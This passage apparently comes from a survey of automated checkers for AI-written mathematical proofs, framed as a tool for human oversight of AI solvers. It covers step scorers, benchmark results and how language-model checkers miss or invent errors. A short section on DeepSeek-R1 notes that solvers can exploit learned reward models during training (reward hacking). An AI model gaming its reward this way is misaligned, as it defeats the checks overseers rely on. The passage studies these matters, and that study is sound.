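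Informal checkers can also flag errors that aren't there. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of the papers, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The model may have found a real error or raised a false alarm. Without knowing how often it is right about such papers, a reader can do little with the verdict except look more closely.

These are stronger reasons to measure how well checkers work and to say exactly what each one has checked than to do without checkers, because human reviewers also miss errors and their approval also creates confidence.

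### Mathematics as a guide to other work

A mathematical statement is usually either true or false, and experts who take enough time tend to agree on whether a proof is correct. Much other work people might give AI systems, such as a policy recommendation or a research plan, has no comparable standard. Success at finding errors in proofs may therefore be weak evidence of success elsewhere. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

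This objection is a good reason to be less optimistic about the detectors, but it does little to weaken the case for needing them. If trained readers struggle to find the first error in an eight-step solution with the reference solution in front of them, there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better on work with vaguer standards. Researchers can test directly whether automated help works on such work, as they have begun to do in other fields.

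This advantage disappears quickly outside mathematics, as an example from physics shows. In a reply to a reader, Woit says that a machine-written mathematics paper contains something worthwhile if it has a formally verified proof of something new and important. He thinks a long machine-written paper on speculative physics gives no such assurance. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from some equations, but not that the equations describe the world.

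### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The four premises fairly clearly support the modest conclusion that automated checks can help people supervise solvers, because there is more work than people can read and programs can find some of the errors. The mathematicians affected by the results seem to want this much. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries it depends on.

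The strong conclusion is that people can't oversee capable solvers at all without automated checks. This needs more than the four premises, because people have other options. They can ask laboratories to publish more slowly, or refuse to rely on a proof until someone understands it. They can also check a sample. If 10 percent of a large collection of manuscripts had serious errors, the chance of finding at least one flawed manuscript among 30 chosen at random would be

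1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96,

or 96 percent, provided that the readers recognise a flawed proof when they see one. A sample like this would tell people roughly how far to trust the solver, and they could refuse to use it if the result was bad. It wouldn't tell them which of the unread manuscripts were wrong, so anyone who needs a particular theorem would still have to check its proof.

All these options take time or limit what the solver can do, and a laboratory in a hurry may reject them. That makes automated checking attractive, but it doesn't show that oversight needs it. The claim that oversight needs it is more plausible when people lack the ability to check proofs, rather than the time. Sampling only works if people can judge the proofs in the sample, and publishing slowly only helps if they eventually understand what they are reading. Five leading physicists didn't claim to fully understand the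 Yang–Mills proof after two weeks with it. Without the formal version, they would have had to work through 1,147 pages or wait for a better explanation, and it's hard to see on what other grounds they could have accepted the result.

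## Models trained to score each step

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a solution and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. An ordinary PRM doesn't explain its scores, so it can score a whole solution in one pass and needs less compute than a critic, which has to write out its analysis word by word. Researchers have mostly used PRMs to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. Much of the published evidence measures how well they do that, but a PRM that is good at picking solutions can still be poor at finding errors.

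### How a step scorer works

Developers usually start from an existing language model. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict a label at the end of each step, as if the label were the next word of the text, and the probability of the label "positive" served as the step's score. Others replace the model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. Either way, training compares each score r with a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and adjusts the model to reduce

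loss = −Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

where the sum runs over the steps. For a correct step, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

A cut-off for the step scores is enough to find errors, but ranking solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given the steps before it. A solution with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90 gets 0.34. The main alternative is to take the lowest score, here 0.40. Multiplying puts long solutions at a disadvantage, since five steps at 0.98 give 0.90 but twenty give 0.67. The choice made little difference in their tests, where ranking by the product selected a right answer on 78.2 percent of problems and ranking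 by the minimum did so on 77.6 percent.

### Labels from people

The labels came from PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built and released. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, all written by one solver based on GPT-4, to 12,000 MATH problems. To take part, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since a reference solution might have biased them towards one approach.

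The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, because labels on obvious errors teach a PRM little. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. They repeated this over ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a simulation with smaller models, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random choice. Because of this selection, only about 14 percent of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, so the set probably has few examples of a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

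For the main comparison, the solver generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, a reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM was compared with an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives a whole solution one score and learns from final answers alone. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which submits the most common answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the PRM's advantage over the ORM at about 8 percent, which implies an ORM score of about 70 percent if that means percentage points, or 72 percent if it means a relative gain. The gap widened as the number of candidates grew. On the easiest problems, extra candidates made the ORM's choices slightly worse, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well.

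The two models' training data differed in size and selection, so this comparison didn't isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM had about ten times as much data, but it was a random sample, while the PRM's consisted largely of wrong solutions that earlier versions had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, using labels from the large PRM in place of human ones. The models trained on step labels still performed clearly better. The small ORMs also improved when the large PRM, rather than a final-answer check, was used to label solutions as correct, probably because this excluded some that had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large PRM picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the ORM and 61.3 percent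 for majority voting.

All these results depend on final answers, so they don't show how many errors the PRM missed. Lightman and colleagues give some examples of missed errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the solver's false count of five ways to swap matching balls, one for each colour, which led to an answer of 5/30, or 1/6. The solver had overlooked that Bob can return either of two balls each time.

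### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without them. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, they give a model the solution up to and including that step and have it write N different endings. If a* is the known answer and aⱼ is the answer that ending j reaches, then

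soft label = (number of endings with aⱼ = a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, and 0 otherwise.

If three of eight endings reach the right answer, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1, or "correct". Wang and colleagues used eight endings per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and they trained their scorer, also called Math-Shepherd, on the hard labels.

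A false step can get a good label if a later mistake cancels it. In the cosine solution from ProcessBench, step 2 uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos 28°. Suppose one of the eight endings uses the identity again, writes cos 28° = cos 152°, and concludes that n = 152. This is the right answer because each use of the identity flips the sign of the cosine, and the two flips cancel. If the other seven endings fail, step 2 has a soft label of 0.125 but a hard label of "correct". An ending could also correct the mistake by starting again, in which case step 2 gets credit for a solution that doesn't use it.

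Sound steps can get bad labels too. If the problem is so hard that an ending from a sound step succeeds only 5 percent of the time, all eight fail with probability

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66,

so about two thirds of such steps get the label "incorrect". Adding endings helps with this but makes lucky successes more common. If a false step leads to the right answer 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34 percent with four endings and 57 percent with eight.

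Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the hard labels. With four endings per step, the hard labels were right for 86 percent of the steps, and they were less accurate with more endings. The sample is small, and the problems are easy enough that the model can usually finish a sound solution, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of labels for olympiad problems.

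The scorer nevertheless chose solutions well. When it chose among 256 solutions to each MATH problem from a solver based on Llama 2, it picked a right answer 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.4 percent for an ORM and 39.4 percent for majority voting. It also beat a scorer trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4, were too unlike those of the open models they tested, and because their own data set was about four times as large. At that point it was reasonable to think human labels might be unnecessary.

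### ProcessBench in 2024

The results were different when Zheng and colleagues tested step scorers on finding the first error. They tested five existing scorers and a sixth that they trained on PRM800K, starting from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives each scorer's balanced F1 scores, with the best average first.

| Step scorer | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
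|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

Most of the scorers were of little use on olympiad problems. Skywork-PRM-7B had the highest score on the school problems, 70.8, but scored only 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The choice of cut-off explains little of the drop. Zheng and colleagues had used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K for the Skywork models, but the best cut-off for Omni-MATH raised the 7B model's score there only to 23.1.

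The scorer with human labels held up much better, although PRM800K contains only MATH problems. It was still far from reliable. On Omni-MATH it passed 86.3 percent of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 29.8 percent of the flawed ones. (General language models with a simple instruction to look for errors could do better, and the best of them did much better.)

### The Qwen team's lessons

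The scorers in that test differed in more than their labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed most of the other differences by training the same 7B model on labels from three sources: sampled endings, a larger language model's judgments of each step, and the human annotators of PRM800K. The last column of the table shows how often each scorer picked a solution with the right answer out of eight, averaged over seven problem sets.

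| Source of labels | Training samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Omni-MATH: first error located | Omni-MATH: sound solutions passed | Right answer picked from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled endings (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% |
| Sampled endings (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
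| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, even though they made up the smallest data set. The two middle rows are the most direct comparison because they use the same solutions. The scorer trained on labels from sampled endings wrongly rejected nearly half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. That is roughly the result to expect if many sound steps in hard problems were labeled incorrect because no sampled ending succeeded, but Zhang and colleagues didn't trace individual rejections to their cause.

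The last column gives almost the opposite ranking, but the differences there are small, and majority voting beat all four scorers with 66.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of test can favor worse scorers, because a scorer gets full credit for accepting flawed reasoning with a right answer, and if it rejects that reasoning it may pick a wrong answer instead. They also found that four of the existing scorers they examined, including Math-Shepherd, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so those scorers were largely judging answers.

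Their explanation is that sampled endings measure how likely a solution is to succeed rather than whether a step is valid. This also affects how to combine the scores. Suppose a sound solution to a hard problem gets 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, as success becomes more likely with each step. The product is only 0.24, even though the solution is now certain to be right. The last score reflects the whole solution, and Zhang and colleagues found that it worked better than the product or the minimum for scorers trained on labels from sampled endings. For scorers trained on labels from people or a judge, the last score worked worse.

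One study combined two sources of cheap labels to improve their accuracy, keeping a solution only if the sampled endings and the judging model placed the first error in the same step. About 40 percent of the 860,000 samples met this condition, and a scorer trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the samples with the judge's labels. The two methods tend to fail for different reasons, which is probably why their agreement is informative, but any error that both miss stays in the data.

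The scorers that Zhang and colleagues released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. They also did much better on hard problems. The larger one scored 87.3 on GSM8K and 71.1 on Omni-MATH, where it located the first error in 64.8 percent of the flawed solutions and passed 78.8 percent of the sound ones.

Zhang and colleagues also reported results for the 521 flawed solutions in ProcessBench that reach the correct final answer. Averaged over the four problem sets, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the first error in 3.8 percent of these solutions, the PRM800K scorer in 38.2 percent, and the new scorers in 53.9 and 58.1 percent. Step scorers are most useful for such solutions, because checking the final answer against an answer key can't reveal the errors. Even the best scorer failed to locate the error in about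 four out of ten.

### Why DeepSeek didn't use them

That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained why it had trained a strong solver without a step scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a solver whose accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. For mathematics, the reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the response. The paper gives three reasons for avoiding learned reward models of any kind in reasoning tasks. In large-scale training, the solver can find ways to score well without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Reward models also take a lot of computing power to retrain, and they complicate the training process.

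Several DeepSeek researchers had worked on Math-Shepherd, so the company wasn't against models that score each step in principle. It also used learned reward models for helpfulness when training R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

These objections apply to using a scorer as a reward, where the solver changes in response to the scores. They apply less to a reader who runs a scorer over a finished solution to decide where to look first. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions is somewhere in between, because the solver doesn't change but the choice still favours solutions that the scorer rates too highly. *VeriGate* (2026) still warns that solvers can exploit systematic faults in PRMs during training, and it calls naive reliance on PRMs as the main reward problematic.

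### Scorers that reason before they score

An ordinary PRM has to judge a step in a single pass, however difficult the step is. Some newer PRMs write an analysis before giving a verdict. *VeriGate* calls these generative and distinguishes them from discriminative scorers, which only output a number. Its examples include ThinkPRM (Khalifa et al., 2025) and GenPRM (Zhao et al., 2025). *R-PRM* (2025) also has the scorer reason about a step before judging it. Writing out the reasoning lets the scorer test a claim, such as cos θ = cos(180° − θ), by trying θ = 30°, and gives a person something to check. But it takes more computing time, and such a scorer differs from a critic mostly in its training.

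*GPRM* (2026) also shows the scorer the rest of the solution. For each step, the scorer checks whether the step is correct in itself, whether it is still relevant to the problem, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. It then marks the step correct or incorrect and uses that verdict when judging the next one. Later steps can expose an earlier mistake, for example by leading to a contradiction. But the last two questions are about usefulness, and a true statement that the solver never uses could fail them without being a process error. The method also needs a complete solution, so a solver can't use it to check a step before drafting the rest.

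### Results from 2026

The Qwen scorers from January 2025 remain competitive. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) proposes a training method that beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2 percent on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still has the best overall result in the paper's comparison, which the paper attributes to the large amount of step-level supervision used to train it. A better scorer may exist outside this comparison, but the result suggests that scorers have improved slowly compared with solvers since January 2025.

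Sampled endings still make poor labels for this task. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a scorer trained on them averaged 27.7 on ProcessBench, and a competing type of automatic label raised the average only to 36.6. Researchers are therefore looking for cheap alternatives. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates labelled steps from planning problems, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites work by Kamoi and colleagues that replaces human labellers with formal verification tools. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels and instead transfers a general language model's ability to judge solutions to a dedicated scorer, which presumably misses the same kinds of errors as that model.

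A scorer can also estimate how far to trust its own scores. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), it outputs an average score μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the scorer is more certain. The step's final score is

s = μ − 0.5 √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.8, a step scores 0.78 if κ = 99 but 0.70 if κ = 3. If the cut-off is 0.75, the scorer flags only the step with κ = 3, where the estimate is less certain. This should reduce missed errors but increase false alarms, and a person who reads the flagged steps may well prefer that. The paper tests the method on problems with images, so its results may not carry over to written proofs.

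Most of this work is hard to apply to proofs. Sampled endings have to be compared with a known final answer, and a proof doesn't have one. People can label the steps of a proof, but PRM800K contains about 800,000 labels on competition problems with short answers, and people who can label research proofs would be much harder to find. ProcessBench consists of short solutions by older models, so a score of 78 on it is weak evidence of how well a step scorer would do on a long proof by a current solver.

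## Language models as proof checkers

A general language model can check a proof when given the problem, the proof and an instruction to look for mistakes. It doesn't need a known final answer or training on labelled steps, and it explains its verdict in words. Kong and colleagues use a fairly typical procedure. The checker reads the problem, a proof with numbered steps and sometimes a reference solution. Its instructions are to accept any valid method, even one that differs from the reference, but to treat a claim as correct only if the proof justifies it. It then writes an assessment, a list of specific errors and the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if it found none. An empty error list means the checker accepts the proof.

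For the cosine solution in ProcessBench, a good reply would reject the solution, point to step 2 and explain that cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Anyone can check that explanation with a calculator, unlike a bare score. A poor reply might also reject the solution but wrongly blame step 1, and a test that only compares verdicts would give both replies full credit.

### From early failures to olympiad proofs

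Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* that the best models of the time struggled to locate mistakes even in simple, clear-cut reasoning tasks, although they could often fix a mistake once someone told them where it was. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged a balanced F1 of 61.9 on ProcessBench. The company's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 87.9, well above the 78.3 of the Qwen team's best step scorer.

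ProcessBench no longer seems to separate strong checkers. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial models from 2026 on it, and none matched o1-mini's earlier score. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers used their own instructions. They also trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on the human labels in PRM800K, and it scored 83.0, about as high as the commercial models. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably about what counts as an error.

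Harder tests use proofs. Hard2Verify has 200 proofs that leading models wrote for 80 olympiad and Putnam problems, with a human label on every step. A proof counts as sound only if every step is sound. IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 model-written solutions to olympiad problems, with human grades. For these two sets, the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on sound proofs and the accuracy on flawed ones. Random guessing would score about 50. For ProcessBench, the table gives balanced F1.

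| Checker | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 |

Current models judge olympiad proofs fairly well, but two checkers with a balanced accuracy of 86 percent can make quite different errors. One might judge about 86 percent of both sound and flawed proofs correctly, while the other accepts every sound proof but misses 28 percent of the flawed ones.

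In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared two large commercial models with four smaller open ones on three sets of olympiad proofs, including IMO-GradingBench. They counted a proof as sound only if human graders had given it full marks, and the models saw no reference solution. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rather small gap given the difference in size. But when asked to judge the same proof three times with the same instructions, the smaller models were up to 25 percent less likely than the large ones to give the same verdict every time.

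Accuracy depended about as much on the wording of the prompt as on the model, so a reported accuracy applies only to that combination of model and prompt. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting lost 27.3 percent in balanced accuracy under a prompt that required strict step-by-step evaluation. This prompt nearly eliminated missed errors for most models, but it also made them reject more correct proofs. The low rate of missed errors alone therefore doesn't show whether the models found the real errors or rejected most proofs.

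### University proofs

Results are worse on university mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade the more than 1,300 proofs that their human experts had marked. The models received an expert-refined marking scheme for each problem. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent, including 74.8 percent of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed the smallest share of the failed proofs, but that was still 38.0 percent.

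DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to that of the experts, 72.2 percent, but mostly because its errors partly cancelled out. It accepted 39.6 percent of the flawed proofs, which raised its pass rate by about 12.8 points, and rejected 12.3 percent of the sound ones, which lowered it by about 8.3. That false-alarm rate was the highest of the seven. A benchmark that uses such a checker could report roughly the right average score for a solver while misjudging one proof in five.

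VerifierBench, which Kong and colleagues built alongside their test of solvers, consists of 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof in full and recorded the first fatal error, along with any smaller, recoverable errors before it. Most tests only compare the checker's verdict with the label, but VerifierBench also uses a second model, gpt-oss-120b, to compare the checker's explanation with the experts' notes. Its comparisons matched human assessments 96.7 percent of the time.

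| Checker | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Score on flawed proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 50.8 |
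| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 |

The last column is an average of partial credits, not the share of flawed proofs that the checker rejected for the right reasons. A rejection earns full credit if it covers every relevant error, three quarters if it finds the main error but misses smaller ones or adds a minor false complaint, and half if it misses the main error. GPT-5.5-xhigh's 55.1 works out at about 0.75 per correct rejection. It would get that average if nearly all its rejections found the main error but had minor faults, or if half were perfect and half missed the main error. The share of flawed proofs that it rejected for broadly the right reason could therefore be anything from about 37 to 73 percent.

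These rates are lower than they would be for a random sample of proofs, because Kong and colleagues had one model judge each candidate proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. They also count a proof as flawed if it contains even one recoverable error, such as a slip in notation, so a checker that reasonably accepts a proof despite such a slip is scored as missing an error. Such choices affect the results substantially, as GPT-5.2 shows. It missed 35 percent of the flawed proofs on VerifierBench, but Naik and colleagues found that it missed only 5 percent on IMO-GradingBench at its high setting.

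*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) instead plants errors in solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad. This gives the researchers more control over the type and severity of each error, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones solvers make themselves.

### What an acceptance is worth

Someone who uses a checker wants to know how likely an accepted proof is to be sound. That depends on the checker's two accuracy rates and also on how many of the proofs were sound in the first place. If p is the share of sound proofs, then with GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates on VerifierBench, the share of accepted proofs that are sound is

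0.789p / (0.789p + 0.267(1 − p)),

where 0.267 is the share of flawed proofs that it accepts. The table applies this to two piles of 1,000 proofs.

| | 900 sound, 100 flawed | 100 sound, 900 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs accepted | 710 | 79 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 27 | 240 |
| Accepted proofs that are sound | 96% | 25% |
| Sound proofs rejected | 190 | 21 |
| Flawed proofs rejected | 73 | 660 |
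| Rejected proofs that are flawed | 28% | 97% |

In the first pile, 90 percent of the proofs were sound before checking, and 96 percent of the accepted proofs are sound. Most of the rejections are false alarms. In the second pile, nearly all the rejections are correct, but three out of four accepted proofs are wrong. The same checker produces both results because its acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by 0.789/0.267, or about 3, whatever the starting odds.

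The second pile is closer to what happens when a solver works on an open problem. If it makes many attempts and one in a hundred is sound, an accepted attempt has about a 3 percent chance of being sound. To reach 95 percent when one proof in ten is sound, a checker that accepts 78.9 percent of the sound proofs would have to miss fewer than one flawed proof in 200. No checker in these tests comes near that. (The calculation also assumes that the two rates stay the same from one pile to another, and they probably don't, because weak solvers tend to make more obvious mistakes.)

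A person can measure the quality of accepted proofs directly by reading some of them. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test on research-level theoretical computer science, one of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh had produced in discussion with a checker, and found all ten correct. This is encouraging, but if only three quarters of such proofs were correct, all ten in a sample would still be correct about 6 percent of the time.

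### How checkers fail

Naik and colleagues read through errors that their model checkers had missed and found two patterns in every model. In the first, the checker repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. Given a proof that combined inequalities invalidly, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced the combination and called it valid. It apparently followed the argument without checking whether the conclusion had to be true.

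In the second pattern, the checker detects a gap, fills it and then accepts the proof. On another olympiad problem, the same model invented the justification missing from an incomplete case analysis. A knowledgeable checker may be especially prone to this. The circle proof never shows that a shortest curve exists, but a checker can supply that fact from its own knowledge without detecting that the solver omitted it. Human readers also fill gaps, which is often right when the gap is trivial but wrong when it is most of the proof.

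The smaller models in that study had a missed-error rate 13.3 points higher than that of the large models on average, while their false-alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points.

Checkers also reject sound proofs over harmless omissions. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 sound proofs on VerifierBench, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. Typical reasons were omitted routine steps or a choice of notation that made no difference. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 sound proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112. In five of the 17 cases, the smaller model treated one convention as required and rejected an equivalent one. In one example of this kind, the checker requires a construction that starts from open intervals and rejects a valid proof that starts from closed ones.

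The errors that GPT-5.5-xhigh missed were mostly gaps rather than false statements.

| What the accepted proof got wrong | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Computational error | 15 | 32 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 | 14 |
| Other | 5 | 13 |
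| All missed errors | 112 | 251 |

Eleven of the 112 are wrong cross-references, such as a line that cites step 4 for an equality from steps 2 and 3. Many readers wouldn't mind missing those. The 51 leaps are more worrying, because a proof can fail at a leap. The 15 computational errors are surprising, since GPT-5.5-xhigh made only one such error in its own failed proofs. Avoiding a mistake and noticing it in someone else's work seem to be partly separate skills.

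Strictness also varies with the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts', on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 marked about 0.15 lower than the experts, who accepted standard calculations without every intermediate step. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that two of the weaker checkers gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

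Researchers found little evidence that models favoured proofs by solvers from their own developer, a bias that people often suspect. After they controlled for proof quality and each checker's general strictness, the estimated effects ranged from −0.014 to +0.033.

### Do better solvers make better checkers?

One might expect a model that can prove a theorem to be good at judging proofs of it. Luong and colleagues, whose result *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* cites, found that Gemini Deep Think graded IMO proofs with only 50 percent accuracy, although it had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. (That test sorts proofs into four grades, so guessing would do considerably worse than 50 percent.)

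Kong and colleagues ranked eleven model configurations by how well they solved 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both of their tests, and again by how well they judged 91 proofs of the same problems. They then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The judging scores took the checkers' reasons into account.

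| Measure of checking | Rank correlation with solving |
|---|---|
| Rejecting flawed proofs | 0.784 |
| Accepting sound proofs | −0.492 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.214 |

Models that were better solvers were clearly better at rejecting flawed proofs, but they also tended to reject more sound ones. The two effects nearly cancelled in the overall score. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best solver, at 62.1 percent, but it accepted only 53.3 percent of the sound proofs and had a balanced F1 of 58.0. GLM-5.2 solved 36.0 percent and had the highest balanced F1, 68.1.

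With only eleven configurations, two of which are the same model at different settings, a correlation of 0.214 is indistinguishable from zero, and even −0.492 could be due to chance. The correlation of 0.784 is much less likely to be due to chance. Strictness rather than insight may account for some of that correlation, because a checker that rejects more proofs of every kind will catch more of the flawed ones. But strictness can't easily explain all of it, since a rejection for the wrong reason earned only half credit.

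An experiment by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suggests that practice at solving problems doesn't automatically make a model better at checking solutions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,200 problems, rewarding correct final answers, then tested it as a checker. Its balanced F1 on ProcessBench fell from 74.3 to 71.2, and it showed no improvement beyond noise on any of the four other tests. A proof-based reward or a larger model could give a different result.

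The strongest available solver isn't necessarily the best checker for oversight. A strong solver is still a sensible choice if missed errors are the main worry and someone can deal with its false alarms.

### Asking in different ways

The easiest remedy is to change the checker's instructions. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs. The search produced twelve prompts. One instructs the checker to try to disprove every lemma with a small counterexample, and another instructs it to check that the conclusion after each "therefore" really follows. A third uses models' tendency to repair proofs silently, by instructing the checker to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair needed any real changes.

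For all but a handful of the 140 proofs, at least one of the twelve prompts led the model to the right error. None of them managed this alone. The harshest, which tells the checker to assume that the proof is wrong, found 108. So this fairly small model often had the knowledge to find an error but didn't use it under a general instruction. (GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors with the help of reference solutions, and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations.)

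Rejecting a proof whenever any of these prompts leads to an objection would produce far too many false alarms. The researchers therefore ran a second search for a balanced set of prompts and a voting rule. The resulting method makes twelve calls with eight prompts, one of which runs five times, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent and the share of proofs on which its verdict stayed the same from 76.8 to 92.0 percent. The gain is more convincing because the agent had tuned the prompts on a different model and on proofs from another set.

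Running the best single prompt twelve times didn't work as well as using different prompts. Suppose the checker accepts a particular proof two thirds of the time. On average, eight of twelve calls will accept it, which is right at the threshold, so the verdict depends on chance. Three rounds of voting would then all give the same verdict only about 30 percent of the time. With different prompts, the checker examines different aspects of the proof, so the votes are less likely to all be unreliable on the same proof. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt was no better than using an ordinary prompt.

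Gonzalez and colleagues got a more discouraging result when they changed the instructions. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without proof, and the correlation between its marks and the experts' was 0.67, compared with 0.69 under the ordinary scheme. They had changed the standard that the checker should apply, so their result is compatible with that of Naik and colleagues, who changed how it should look for errors.

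### Training a checker to give good reasons

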